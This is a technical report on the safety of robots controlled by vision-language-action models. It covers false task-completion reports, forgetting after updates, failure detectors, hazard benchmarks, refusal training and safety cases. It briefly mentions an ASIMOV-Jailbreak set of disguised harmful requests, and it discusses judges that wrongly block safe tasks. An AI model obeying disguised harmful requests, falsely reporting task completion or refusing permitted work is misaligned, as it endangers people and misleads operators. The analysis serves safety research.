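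*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) counted episodes in which a policy closed its gripper on nothing, carried nothing or released nothing. OpenVLA did at least one of these in 70 percent of episodes on one benchmark, and π0.5 did so in 40 percent on another. Stronger models make this mistake less often but still make it. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a general vision-language model controlled a simulated robot and succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes. In 25 of the 63 failures, it declared the task complete too early.

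These errors become more serious when other software or people rely on the result. Suppose the packing arm signals that the table is clear while a knife is still on it. A planner may then start the next job, or the packer may reach across without looking. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested a planner that receives such signals from a separate success detector. An error rate of 10 percent did no harm, but at higher rates, false reports of completion sharply reduced performance because the planner moved on too soon.

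A benchmark's success check can accept outcomes that should count as failures. *PermVLA* (2026) describes a task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. The simulator checks only that the pot touches the stove in the right area, so a pot lying on its side counts as a success. A supplier's success rate may therefore include runs in which a full pot would have spilled hot soup.

Policies may also act without an instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six policies an empty instruction. Five completed some task in 30.5 to 94 percent of episodes, and the sixth moved its arm in every episode. An engineer who wants the arm to stay still between jobs therefore cannot rely on an empty instruction and needs a monitored standstill.

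### When a new version forgets

Manufacturers and customers fine-tune policies, which means they continue training them on new data, for instance to add a product. This can destroy older skills. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot learned new tasks with 93 percent success, but its average success rate on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8 to 16.6 percent. On six of them it fell to zero. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) trained a policy on ten tasks one after another. With plain fine-tuning, success on an earlier task fell by an average of 76.8 percentage points from its peak.

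Forgetting is not inevitable, though. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting on data from real robots but largely avoided it by mixing old examples into the new training data. The title of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) states the opposite finding. How much a model forgets seems to depend on the model and the training method, which is a good reason to test each new version.

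An update can also improve the average while making particular cases worse. Lee and colleagues retrained their policies to stop acting on grasps that had not happened. The new versions corrected 40 percent of the task executions that had failed before, and preserved on average 89 percent of the behaviour that had been good. For policies that had mostly failed, this was a clear gain. If the same two rates applied to a policy with 90 percent success, the update would make it worse:

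$$0.90 \times 0.89 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.84$$

The type of failure may also change. Suh and colleagues trained a policy that had no proprioception on black wrist images. With a frozen wrist image, this policy exceeded joint speed limits 0.39 percent of the time, compared with 2.93 percent without that training, but it touched other objects 10 percent of the time, up from 6 percent. An engineer who had chosen safeguards for the old version's speed would have to reassess the risk of contact.

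Remote updates make such changes faster and more uniform. One update can give all 1,000 robots in a fleet the same new weakness overnight. Frequent updates also make it harder to measure how often the robots fail. A fleet of that size needs to run for nine months with an unchanged policy to show a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a company that updates its policy every month would never complete those nine months.

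If each robot learns on site, every building soon has a different version of the model. *ROAD-VLA* (2026) continued to train policies in simulation while they were running. Average success rose from 85 to 88 percent in familiar scenes and from 69 to 73 percent in changed ones, which left a gap of about 15 points between the two. TR 5469 rules out such learning where the AI can affect a safety function, and ARC caps the robot's autonomy.

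### Gates and plans for updates

With a gated update, the manufacturer releases a new version only after it passes a fixed set of tests. The old and new versions should face the same scenes, because the overall success rate can rise even when the new version fails in scenes the old one handled. A version that succeeds in 92 of 100 scenes instead of 90 may have succeeded in seven where the old one failed and failed in five where the old one succeeded. If all five involve glass bottles, the customer has a new hazard. The tests therefore need a separate limit for each skill and each known hazard, and the manufacturer should keep the old version ready in case the new one causes trouble. Small tests can easily miss a new fault. A skill that now fails one time in ten still has a 35 percent chance of ten successes in a row.

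A change plan goes further by setting out in advance which changes are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices with AI. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, their tests and their effect on risk, and can then make them without a new application. A robot maker's plan might allow new carton sizes up to 5 kg after 300 clean trials but require a new risk assessment for glass, higher speeds or a different camera. This would fit the EU Machinery Regulation quite well, because a digital change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee it. Such a plan keeps a capability description valid only for the changes it names, and only if the tests would reveal a lost skill.

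Existing descriptions and scales have room for part of this information:

| Property | Field a description needs | Does a scheme have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success varies with the scene | Success rate for each condition, with the range tested | Partly. One policy catalogue records "measured support", and ISO 22166 lets suppliers add properties |
| Changes combine badly | Combinations tested | No |
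| Images can be old or missing | Response to each sensor fault and the time it takes | Partly. The IEEE example scale grades the robot's reaction to faults in general |
| The policy misjudges completion | Independent check of the result and rate of false completions | Partly. ECM contracts state the promised result but no error rate |
| The policy moves without an instruction | Behaviour between jobs | No |
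| New versions behave differently | Version tested, tests repeated and skills lost | Partly. LEA records how the policy learns, and a T0 to T5 level can expire |

### Can a failure detector replace the description?

Some developers would reply that nobody has to list every condition if the robot can tell when it is failing. Such detectors exist, and the better ones add almost no computing time. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, read a policy's progress from its internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the share of the task still to do, $\hat{\zeta}$. If successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average, the warning score after $t$ steps is

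$$s = \hat{\zeta} - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If half the usual time has passed and the formula estimates that 80 percent of the task remains, the score is 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

They tested it on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures, against detectors that had also learned from examples of failure. With thresholds that cause false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, the detectors had found these shares of the failures by each point in the run:

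| Detector | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

These detection rates are high enough to help decide when to call a technician but far too low for a safety function. The best detector here misses 23 percent of the failures, more than twice what even SIL 1 allows. Many alarms also come so late that a simple timer would soon reveal the failure anyway.

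False alarms are also a problem for a policy that usually succeeds. If the packing arm did 1,000 jobs with 98 percent success, the progress probe would detect about 13 of the 20 failures, only four of them in the first half of the job. It would also interrupt 49 jobs that were going well. A supervisor who sees about four false alarms for every real one may soon start to ignore all of the alarms.

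On a real robot arm, the probe averaged 0.78 over six tasks at separating good moments from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.80 for putting a knife in a bowl but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a few spilled beans are hard to see. The coffee score rose to 0.84 when Bhardwaj and colleagues left that task out of the probe's training. This rise is hard to explain and suggests that 20 runs per task are too few for a stable figure.

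*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two other signals: how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data, and how much each new action chunk contradicts the previous one. On LIBERO-Plus, the combined detector scored 0.94 out of 1 for the policy X-VLA but 0.72 for π0.5, on a measure that rewards finding failures without false alarms. A detector therefore needs its own description, including the policy and conditions it was tested on, and its reference data need updating after each fine-tuning. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the detector can miss failures in which the policy stops confidently or ignores its instruction, which include many false completions, and that robots near people cannot rely on it alone.

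An alarm also needs an effective response. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 points for four policies but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT, so the right response depends on the policy. *Body and Soul* (2026) identifies recovery, rather than detection, as the bottleneck. It also estimates that the robot chose the wrong target in 24 percent of one policy's failures. A detector based on delays and jerky movements may miss such failures, because the robot can reach smoothly for the wrong object.

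The larger limitation for the safety engineer is that these detectors only check for task failure. They would not raise an alarm if the packing arm put a knife in the bin without pausing.

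## Instructions and hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can make the same movement to hand a baby a toy or a knife. The danger depends on what the object is and who receives it. It can also depend on the destination, because pouring water onto a power strip instead of into a glass can electrocute someone. In a care home, it may depend on who has the authority to decide. Eide and Holt give the example of a resident who asks a robot for insulin. The robot may be able to fetch it, but medication is the nursing staff's responsibility, so the robot should refuse and call a nurse.

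Limits on force, speed and distance do not account for these differences. If the toy and the knife have a similar shape and weight, a safety filter computes the same value of $h$ for both and permits both movements. A separation limit that kept the knife away from the baby would also keep the toy away.

### Safe and dangerous versions of one task

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs make such distinctions. It uses pairs of simulated tasks that require similar movements, one safe and one dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. The full collection has 51 dangerous scenarios, which cover electrical, fire, chemical and personal hazards as well as food, privacy and property. The main test used ten pairs.

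Without the safe version, a tester could not tell whether a policy that fails to push a fork into a socket detected the danger or lacked the skill. Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got. An attempt reaches the critical point when the gripper or the object enters a position from which harm is imminent, such as the area around the socket. A policy that drops the fork there has failed at the task without refusing it.

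They fine-tuned four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks and none of dangerous ones. These are the averages over the ten pairs:

| Policy | Safe task completed | Dangerous task completed | Critical point reached in dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The policies that were better at the safe tasks were also better at the dangerous ones, and both success rates rose as fine-tuning went on. The training taught the policies to reproduce movements, and the data did not mark any instruction as forbidden.

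The small gap between π0's two success rates is weak evidence of restraint, because π0 reached the critical point almost as often in the dangerous tasks (61 percent) as in the safe ones (66 percent). The clearest exception was putting an egg in a microwave, where the rate fell from 35 percent in the safe version to 11 percent in the dangerous one. π0 may have recognised the hazard, but the two versions used different objects, and the one in the dangerous version may have been harder to handle.

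Counting collisions separately from task success does not reveal this problem. In a benchmark such as SafeLIBERO, a robot that pushed a fork into a live socket without hitting anything else would count as both successful and collision-free.

The results were similar on a real Franka arm controlled by π0. The props were a disconnected power strip, an unlit cigarette and a doll in place of the baby. The arm completed 46.0 percent of the safe trials and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones across five groups of tasks. It completed the dangerous handover to the doll in 82 of 100 trials.

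Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports similar tests by Robocurve. In one, testers put a baguette and a baby doll in front of a robot and told it to stab the object that was not the bread. Robots exceeded Robocurve's accepted level of risk in 27 percent of the tests, and in 88 percent when the testers blurred the camera images.

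### What the ASIMOV tests measure

Many robots have a separate vision-language model that plans the work and passes each step to a VLA. This planner could refuse a dangerous step, provided it recognises the danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested general models for this ability with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. It has three parts:

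| Part | Material | Task for the model | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios based on US hospital reports | Identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; the best reached 74% on the effect of an action |
| Video | 287 generated clips | Recognise a risk and find the last moment to prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of clips |
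| Constraints | 164 images, each with a rule about the robot | Point only to objects that the rule permits | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were better at recognising a danger in a written description than at judging how an action would affect it. They were also less accurate with video than with text, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. Smaller models generally scored even lower, which matters because a robot often needs a fast model that runs on its own computer.

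In the constraints part, a typical rule is that the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. The model breaks the rule if it points to anything heavier. According to the paper's introduction, every model had a violation rate of at least 30 percent, though the lowest rate in the results section is 38.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 most often broke rules about the gripper's shape and type, which accounted for 26 percent of its violations. GPT-5 broke these rules and rules about materials most often, with each accounting for 20 percent of its violations.

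These figures do not show how often a robot would do something dangerous, because the models only pointed at objects in pictures. Eide and Holt overreach by citing the violation rate as evidence that models fail to refuse the request for insulin, since refusing it requires understanding authority rather than grippers. Some of the rules don't need a model. Nobody can reliably judge a box's weight from a photograph, but a force sensor in the wrist can measure it as soon as the arm starts to lift.

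### Results since 2025

Google DeepMind has since released several planning models for robots. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes the April version as the company's safest robotics model yet. It reports that the Gemini Robotics-ER models recognised injury risks 6 percent better in text and 10 percent better in video than the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash.

In July 2026, the company released Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA, together with a new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article from a software vendor, gives these scores from Google's comparison:

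| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The high violation rates of 2025 therefore probably no longer apply to the best models. If the first column measured the same thing as ASIMOV-2.0's constraints part, the lowest violation rate would have fallen from 38.6 to 2.1 percent, but it is unclear whether Google used the same images and scoring. The table also shows that a buyer can learn little from the phrase "safest model yet", since three months later the April model scored about half as well as its general-purpose competitors.

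*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planner stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes the work by itself once the area is clear, but the humanoid in the Siemens cell waits for an operator to reset it. A score of 93 percent is also far below what a safety function needs. If every error were a missed person and people approached 20 times an hour, the planner would miss more than one person an hour. Google DeepMind's earlier *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this stopping feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

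The July release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner's decisions while it directs a robot. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls (commands to other software, such as the VLA), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The test is closer to a robot's actual work than pointing at pictures. The launch posts don't include its scores, and Utomo notes that Google put them in a separate technical report.

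### Intended use without a list of tasks

The manual for a conventional packing arm can list every task in its intended use, because somebody programmed each one. No finite list can cover the tasks of a robot that takes free-form instructions. Even 10 actions, 200 objects and 20 destinations make 40,000 possible instructions. Testing each one 300 times, at one minute per trial, would take one robot about 23 years of continuous operation.

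The manufacturer may not know everything the robot can do. Google DeepMind advertises *Gemini Robotics 2* as able to complete tasks it has not been trained on. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, the company specifically trained the model for every task in its launch video. Both can be true, but then the video shows only abilities the company already knew about, and nobody has a list of the others.

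A broad prohibition on safety-critical use does not solve the problem. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, this would exclude most jobs for a heavy humanoid near people, although Parada promotes the new models for working alongside humans. A company that builds the planner into a robot still has to define the robot's intended use, and would have to explain to an assessor why the planner's developer excludes such work.

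The risk assessment also has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a worker might bypass a conventional machine's light curtain to save time. If a robot responds to speech, anyone within earshot, including a child, can misuse it with a single sentence, even without bad intentions. Someone clearing a kitchen counter may tell the robot to put a phone on the cooktop without noticing that the cooktop is hot.

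An engineer cannot list all such sentences but can list harmful combinations of objects. Chen and colleagues generated their scenarios this way, by combining hazard sources, such as forks and cleaning agents, with things they could affect, such as sockets, pet bowls and babies. At a packing station, 15 hazardous objects and 10 people or things they could harm would make 150 pairs, which a team could review in a few days. The list would still omit hazards from objects that seem harmless, such as a roll of tape the robot leaves on a walkway.

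### Restricting what the robot accepts

The manufacturer can limit the robot to a menu, for example three types of box and two destinations. The list of tasks is then finite again, so the engineer can test every combination. However, the robot then rejects everything else, including harmless requests that a customer may have bought a VLA to handle.

A menu that includes "clear the table" also does not help when there is a knife on the table. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) explains that rule-based guardrails can block explicit hazards but have difficulty when the instruction is neutral and the danger develops during the task. These guardrails also abort the task, which isn't always safe, since a robot that stops after switching on a stove leaves it on.

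A less restrictive method uses a second model to assess each instruction together with a camera image. Chen and colleagues tried this with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. If the model classified a task as dangerous, the arm did not move.

| Hazard | Dangerous tasks blocked | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
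| Personal | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge blocked none of the property hazards, such as throwing valuables into a bin. A separate comparison varied the judge's inputs. With both the instruction and the image, it blocked 83 percent of the dangerous tasks and 14 percent of the safe ones. With only the instruction, it blocked 92 percent of the dangerous tasks but also 25 percent of the safe ones. With only the image, it blocked 24 percent of the dangerous tasks.

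Wrongly blocked tasks matter more in a workplace than in a test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous tasks. Suppose people give a robot 1,000 instructions, and ten are dangerous. At the rates for both inputs, the judge would block about eight of the ten dangerous instructions and 137 of the 990 harmless ones. Staff who had to override it that often would probably soon do so without checking the instruction.

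The judge also took about three seconds per answer, so Chen and colleagues consulted it at the start of a task and then about every 20 control steps, using its latest answer in between. An arm moving at 250 mm/s covers 76 cm in the time one answer takes, so the answer may come too late if a child's hand or a knife enters the arm's path.

### Training and prompting a robot to refuse

Chen and colleagues also trained the policies themselves to refuse. For each safe demonstration, they added an automatically generated one in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, begins to approach and then returns to its starting position. This greatly reduced dangerous behaviour in simulation, where π0 completed 4 percent of the dangerous tasks instead of 33 percent, and its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36 percent.

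On the real arm, the change was even larger:

| Task group | Safe, before | Safe, after | Dangerous, before | Dangerous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing objects to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |

The average success rate for safe tasks rose from 46.0 to 47.4 percent, so the arm seems to have wrongly refused few of them. It may still have refused some, because success rates do not distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt, and two of the groups got worse. The arm completed 2 of 500 dangerous trials, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.3 percent on the completion rate for these five kinds of instruction.

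The bound does not apply to other hazards. Chen and colleagues generated the refusals from the same scenario structure that they used for testing, so the policies may have learned to recognise particular objects rather than danger in general. The remaining failures in simulation support this suspicion, because they were concentrated where the safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded alike, as in handing things to a baby. The policies mostly refused the more obvious hazards, such as sockets and stoves.

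A developer can also write the rules into the planner's instructions, as in the constraints part of ASIMOV-2.0, but the 2025 violation rates show that a written rule alone was not enough. Giving the models more computation before they answered usually helped, especially with the smaller ones. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples of listing every object, checking each against the rule and only then answering. Its violation rate fell below those of all the major models they had tested. They found no significant loss of pointing accuracy, but pointing accuracy does not measure how often the model wrongly left out a permitted object.

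A robot also has to refuse harmful requests when people disguise them. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred disguised requests that Google released with its next VLA. The general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. At Argon's rate, someone who tried 200 such requests could still expect one to work. The result is for Argon, which Google used in training the new VLA, so it does not show how often the VLA itself would refuse.

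Trained refusals may not last, either. A customer who fine-tunes a policy for a new product normally uses demonstrations of successful work, which contain no refusals. Policies can lose older skills in such training, and they might lose refusals in the same way. The manufacturer would then have to repeat the tests with dangerous instructions for every new version, even one meant only to pack another size of box.

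## Writing a capability statement that a safety case can use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. Britain's armed forces, railways and nuclear industry use them. A company can also write one for a robot with a learned policy that will work among its workers, but it first has to state what the robot will attempt, where it will work and which devices will stop it.

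Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person". The evidence might be a record of measured stopping distances. The argument is the reasoning that connects the record to the claim, for instance that testers used the heaviest load and the most slippery permitted floor. "The robot is adequately safe" is too vague to support directly, so the writers keep dividing it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

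*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that even a well-trained VLA cannot guarantee safe execution. Claims about preventing injury therefore have to rest mainly on independent protective functions, and the capability statement shows which hazards those functions do not cover.

### From a description to safety requirements

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case. The two main claims in the case are that the system is safe enough inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe enough if it leaves that context. The first three of the method's eight stages turn a description of the robot into safety requirements.

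For example, a wheeled robot with an arm might work in a warehouse aisle. A VLA controls the arm, which moves totes (plastic boxes of stock) between the shelves and a rack on the robot's base. Conventional software drives the base.

The engineer first defines what the robot does autonomously, which may be only part of its work. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load and unload its packages. If a person has to supervise the tote robot, the description must also state who is responsible for what.

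The engineer next specifies the operating domain, and the hard part is choosing the level of detail. An office robot's domain might include "doors", but some sensors cannot detect a glass door, so the engineer also has to specify the material. Too much detail, however, creates more combinations than anyone can analyse. The domain must also include people and things that have no part in the robot's task, such as an electrician on a ladder.

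The engineer then describes scenarios that can occur within the domain, and validates both the domain and the scenarios with reviews, simulations and field data. Some scenarios will still be missing, and nobody will have assessed their risks.

A hazardous scenario in SACE combines what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. To find these scenarios, the analyst compares the real situation with what the robot believes and goes through each option. Suppose a worker in the next aisle reaches through the shelf and puts a hand on a tote that the robot is about to take:

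| Hand on the tote | Robot's belief | Robot pulls the tote | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hand | Possible injury | No injury |
| Yes | No hand | Possible injury | No injury, by luck |
| No | Hand | Normal work | Needless delay |
| No | No hand | Normal work | Needless delay |

This analysis assumes that understanding the scene and deciding what to do are separate steps. A VLA turns images into movements directly, so the engineer usually cannot find out whether it detected a hand. The method still works because SACE leaves what the robot detected out of the final hazardous scenario, which is that the robot is taking a tote, a hand is on it, and the robot pulls.

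In the third stage, the engineer writes requirements for behaviour an outside observer can see, in a fixed form such as "when a person is within 1.9 m, the robot shall stop its base and arm". This requirement does not protect the worker in the next aisle, because a laser scanner on the base cannot detect a person through a shelf full of totes. The engineer therefore goes back to the operating domain and permits only shelves with closed backs, a kind of revision that is an expected part of SACE.

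The method does not define "sufficiently safe", so the company has to supply a definition, which can be difficult. When the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards for self-driving cars, such as "as safe as a competent and careful driver", none won a majority.

### Attributes, ranges and exclusions

The car industry already has formats for describing operating domains. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes ISO 34503, which provides one for cars at SAE Levels 3 and 4. The standard distinguishes the conditions a vehicle can handle from the conditions where someone wants to use it. For the tote robot, the supplier would list the conditions the robot can handle, and the integrator would measure the conditions at the site, including the light at the far end of the last aisle at night.

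*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes another format, ASAM OpenODD, which sorts attributes into scenery, environment, and dynamic objects such as pedestrians. A capability statement for a tote robot needs all three categories and another for the objects the robot picks up, which have no obvious place in a format for cars.

Each attribute should have a measurable range, since nobody can check "good lighting". The domain may also exclude places that the robot could physically navigate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a crowded hospital corridor that a robot can navigate but the hospital closes to it at certain hours.

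For the tote robot, the domain might look like this. All its numbers, and those in the rest of the example, are illustrative.

| Attribute | Permitted | How the robot or site detects a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Aisles 1–12, at least 2.2 m wide, shelves with closed backs | Position on the map; monthly inspection of the shelves |
| Floor | Dry, slope up to 2% | Wheel slip |
| Light | 200–1,000 lux | Light sensor, set to 230 and 950 lux |
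| Totes | Closed, 600 × 400 mm, up to 12 kg | Barcode, lid sensor, force sensor set to 11.5 kg |
| Contents | No glass, blades or liquids | Stock database |
| People | Trained adult staff | None on the robot; doors that open with a badge |
| Cameras | In calibrated position, images under 0.2 s old | Reference marks on the robot, image numbers |
| Hours | Not during floor cleaning, 22:00–23:00 | Clock |

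Anything the table does not mention should count as excluded. Otherwise, a new type of tote with a handle on top would be permitted just because nobody had thought of it.

### Noticing that the robot has left its domain

Every such table leaves open who or what handles a departure from the stated environment. Philip Koopman, the main contributor to the vehicle safety standard UL 4600, raises this question in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025).

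Some limits are easy to monitor, but others need a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses the speed of its automatic windscreen wipers to judge whether the rain is too heavy. Sensors are also inaccurate and slow, so the robot should act before it reaches the true limit, which is why the light sensor above has narrower settings than the domain. A lamp flickering around 230 lux would make the robot keep stopping and starting. The robot can avoid this by treating itself as outside the domain for a minimum time after each departure.

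Wheel slip is a poor proxy for a wet floor because the robot detects it only once it is on the wet area. A wet floor matters mainly because it lengthens the protective stop. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m, the separation formula gives a required distance of 1.82 m, so a protective field of 1.9 m is enough. If water halves the deceleration, the required distance rises to 2.87 m, and a robot with a 1.9 m field would stop too late for somebody walking towards it.

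SACE allows for such cases with a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that applies after a fault or a change. After the first slip, a rated function could limit the tote robot to 0.6 m/s, a speed at which 1.9 m is enough even on the wet floor. This limit wouldn't apply before the first slip, so staff also have to close an aisle after a spill.

Bloomfield and colleagues divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the tote robot, the light sensor would be an environment guard, the check for old images a health guard, and a limit on where the arm may go a behaviour guard.

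None of these guards can detect whether a scene resembles the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that limits written for the whole system do not always match the limits of the data. If the developers recorded every demonstration at about 500 lux, an aisle at 240 lux is inside the written domain but much darker than any of the training demonstrations.

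A learned detector might pick up the difference. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check whether the current step has gone outside its domain or failed, but the model only reports the result and does not control the robot. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because each would need its own training, assurance and operating domain. This is a good reason for a safety case to use learned detectors only in addition to the simple sensors.

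The robot also needs a safe response once it is outside its operating limits. Stopping and calling for help suits a wheeled robot, which stays upright without power, but Hawkins and colleagues list obstruction as a possible hazard of stopping and waiting. In a 2.2 m aisle, a stationary robot could block the way out during a fire.

### The tote robot's statement

With the domain settled, the supplier can write the complete statement. The last column shows what supports each entry.

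| Field | Illustrative entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Body limits | 150 kg without load; top speed 1.5 m/s; lifts 12 kg to 1.6 m; Class II; stable without power | Standards define the terms; measurement supplies the values |
| Tasks accepted | Move one closed tote between shelf and onboard rack, on a command from the warehouse system; no spoken instructions | Manufacturer's decision |
| Operating domain | As in the table above | Format borrowed from cars; no agreed list of attributes for learned policies |
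| Measured success | 594 of 600 independent trials; at least 98.0% with 95% confidence | Tests |
| Known failure conditions | Totes wedged together, reflective tape, sunlight from the loading door | Tests; no method shows that the list is complete |
| Protective stop | Person within 1.9 m; PL d, PFHD 2 × 10⁻⁷ | ISO 13849-1 |
| Speed limit | 1 m/s; PL d, PFHD 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | ISO 13849-1 |
| Emergency stop | Buttons on all sides; PL d | ISO 13849-1 |
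| Expected demand rate | 8 protective stops an hour, measured over 200 hours; at most 20 | Site trial; no agreed way to predict it for a new policy |
| Version | Policy 3.2, camera calibration 14, checksum of the safety settings | Manufacturer's records |
| Re-testing | After any change to the policy, cameras, gripper, totes or aisles; above 20 stops an hour; after an unexplained incident | No agreed number of tests |

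The fields in a capability statement depend on each other. The protective stop needs a protective field of only 1.9 m because the speed limit holds the robot to 1 m/s. At the full 1.5 m/s, it would need 2.63 m. Because the stop relies on the speed limit, a cautious engineer adds the two PFHD values, which gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, still within PL d.

Contactor wear determines the maximum demand rate. With a B10D of two million cycles and 3,840 working hours a year, the contactors would wear out within the usual 20-year mission time if the robot made more than 26 stops an hour, so a limit of 20 an hour leaves some margin.

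Alongside the success rate, the capability statement should break down the failures by consequence. Suppose that in four of the six failures the robot left the tote where it was, in one it dropped the tote, and in one it left the tote sticking out over the edge of the shelf. When the robot drops a tote, the protective stop has normally kept people at a distance. But a tote left over the edge may fall hours later, when the robot has gone and somebody is standing below.

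One such failure in 600 trials gives an upper bound of 0.79 percent on the failure rate. At 30 moves an hour, the robot would leave a tote like this about every 20 hours at the measured rate and about every four hours at the upper bound. None of the three protective functions in the statement prevents this failure. The engineer has to add one that does, such as a sensor that detects whether the tote is fully on the shelf, or restrict the robot to low shelves.

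The known failure conditions need similar treatment. The light sensor can detect sunlight from the loading door, and staff can remove reflective tape from the shelves. Wedged totes are harder to handle, because the robot may pull out two at once and drop the second. If no sensor can detect wedged totes reliably, the statement has to require a gap between totes, and the warehouse has to maintain that gap.

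The standards cover the fields that describe the body and the protective functions. Tests can supply the success rate, the stopping times and the demand rate for one version at one site. There is no agreed method for finding every condition that affects the policy, predicting the demand rate after an update, or deciding how much testing an update needs. A supplier should mark the entries on these three points as judgements and give the reasons for them.

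### UL 4600 and UL 3115

The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), lists many topics for developers to consider, including foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Koopman said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers have to address only the items that matter for their vehicle.

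UL 4600 lets the developer choose the technology. According to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, the safety case must argue credibly that the vehicle's sensors will detect and classify relevant objects within the operating domain. Underwriters Laboratories, the non-profit that issues the standard, states that UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Conforming to it would therefore not settle whether one badly placed tote every 20 hours is acceptable.

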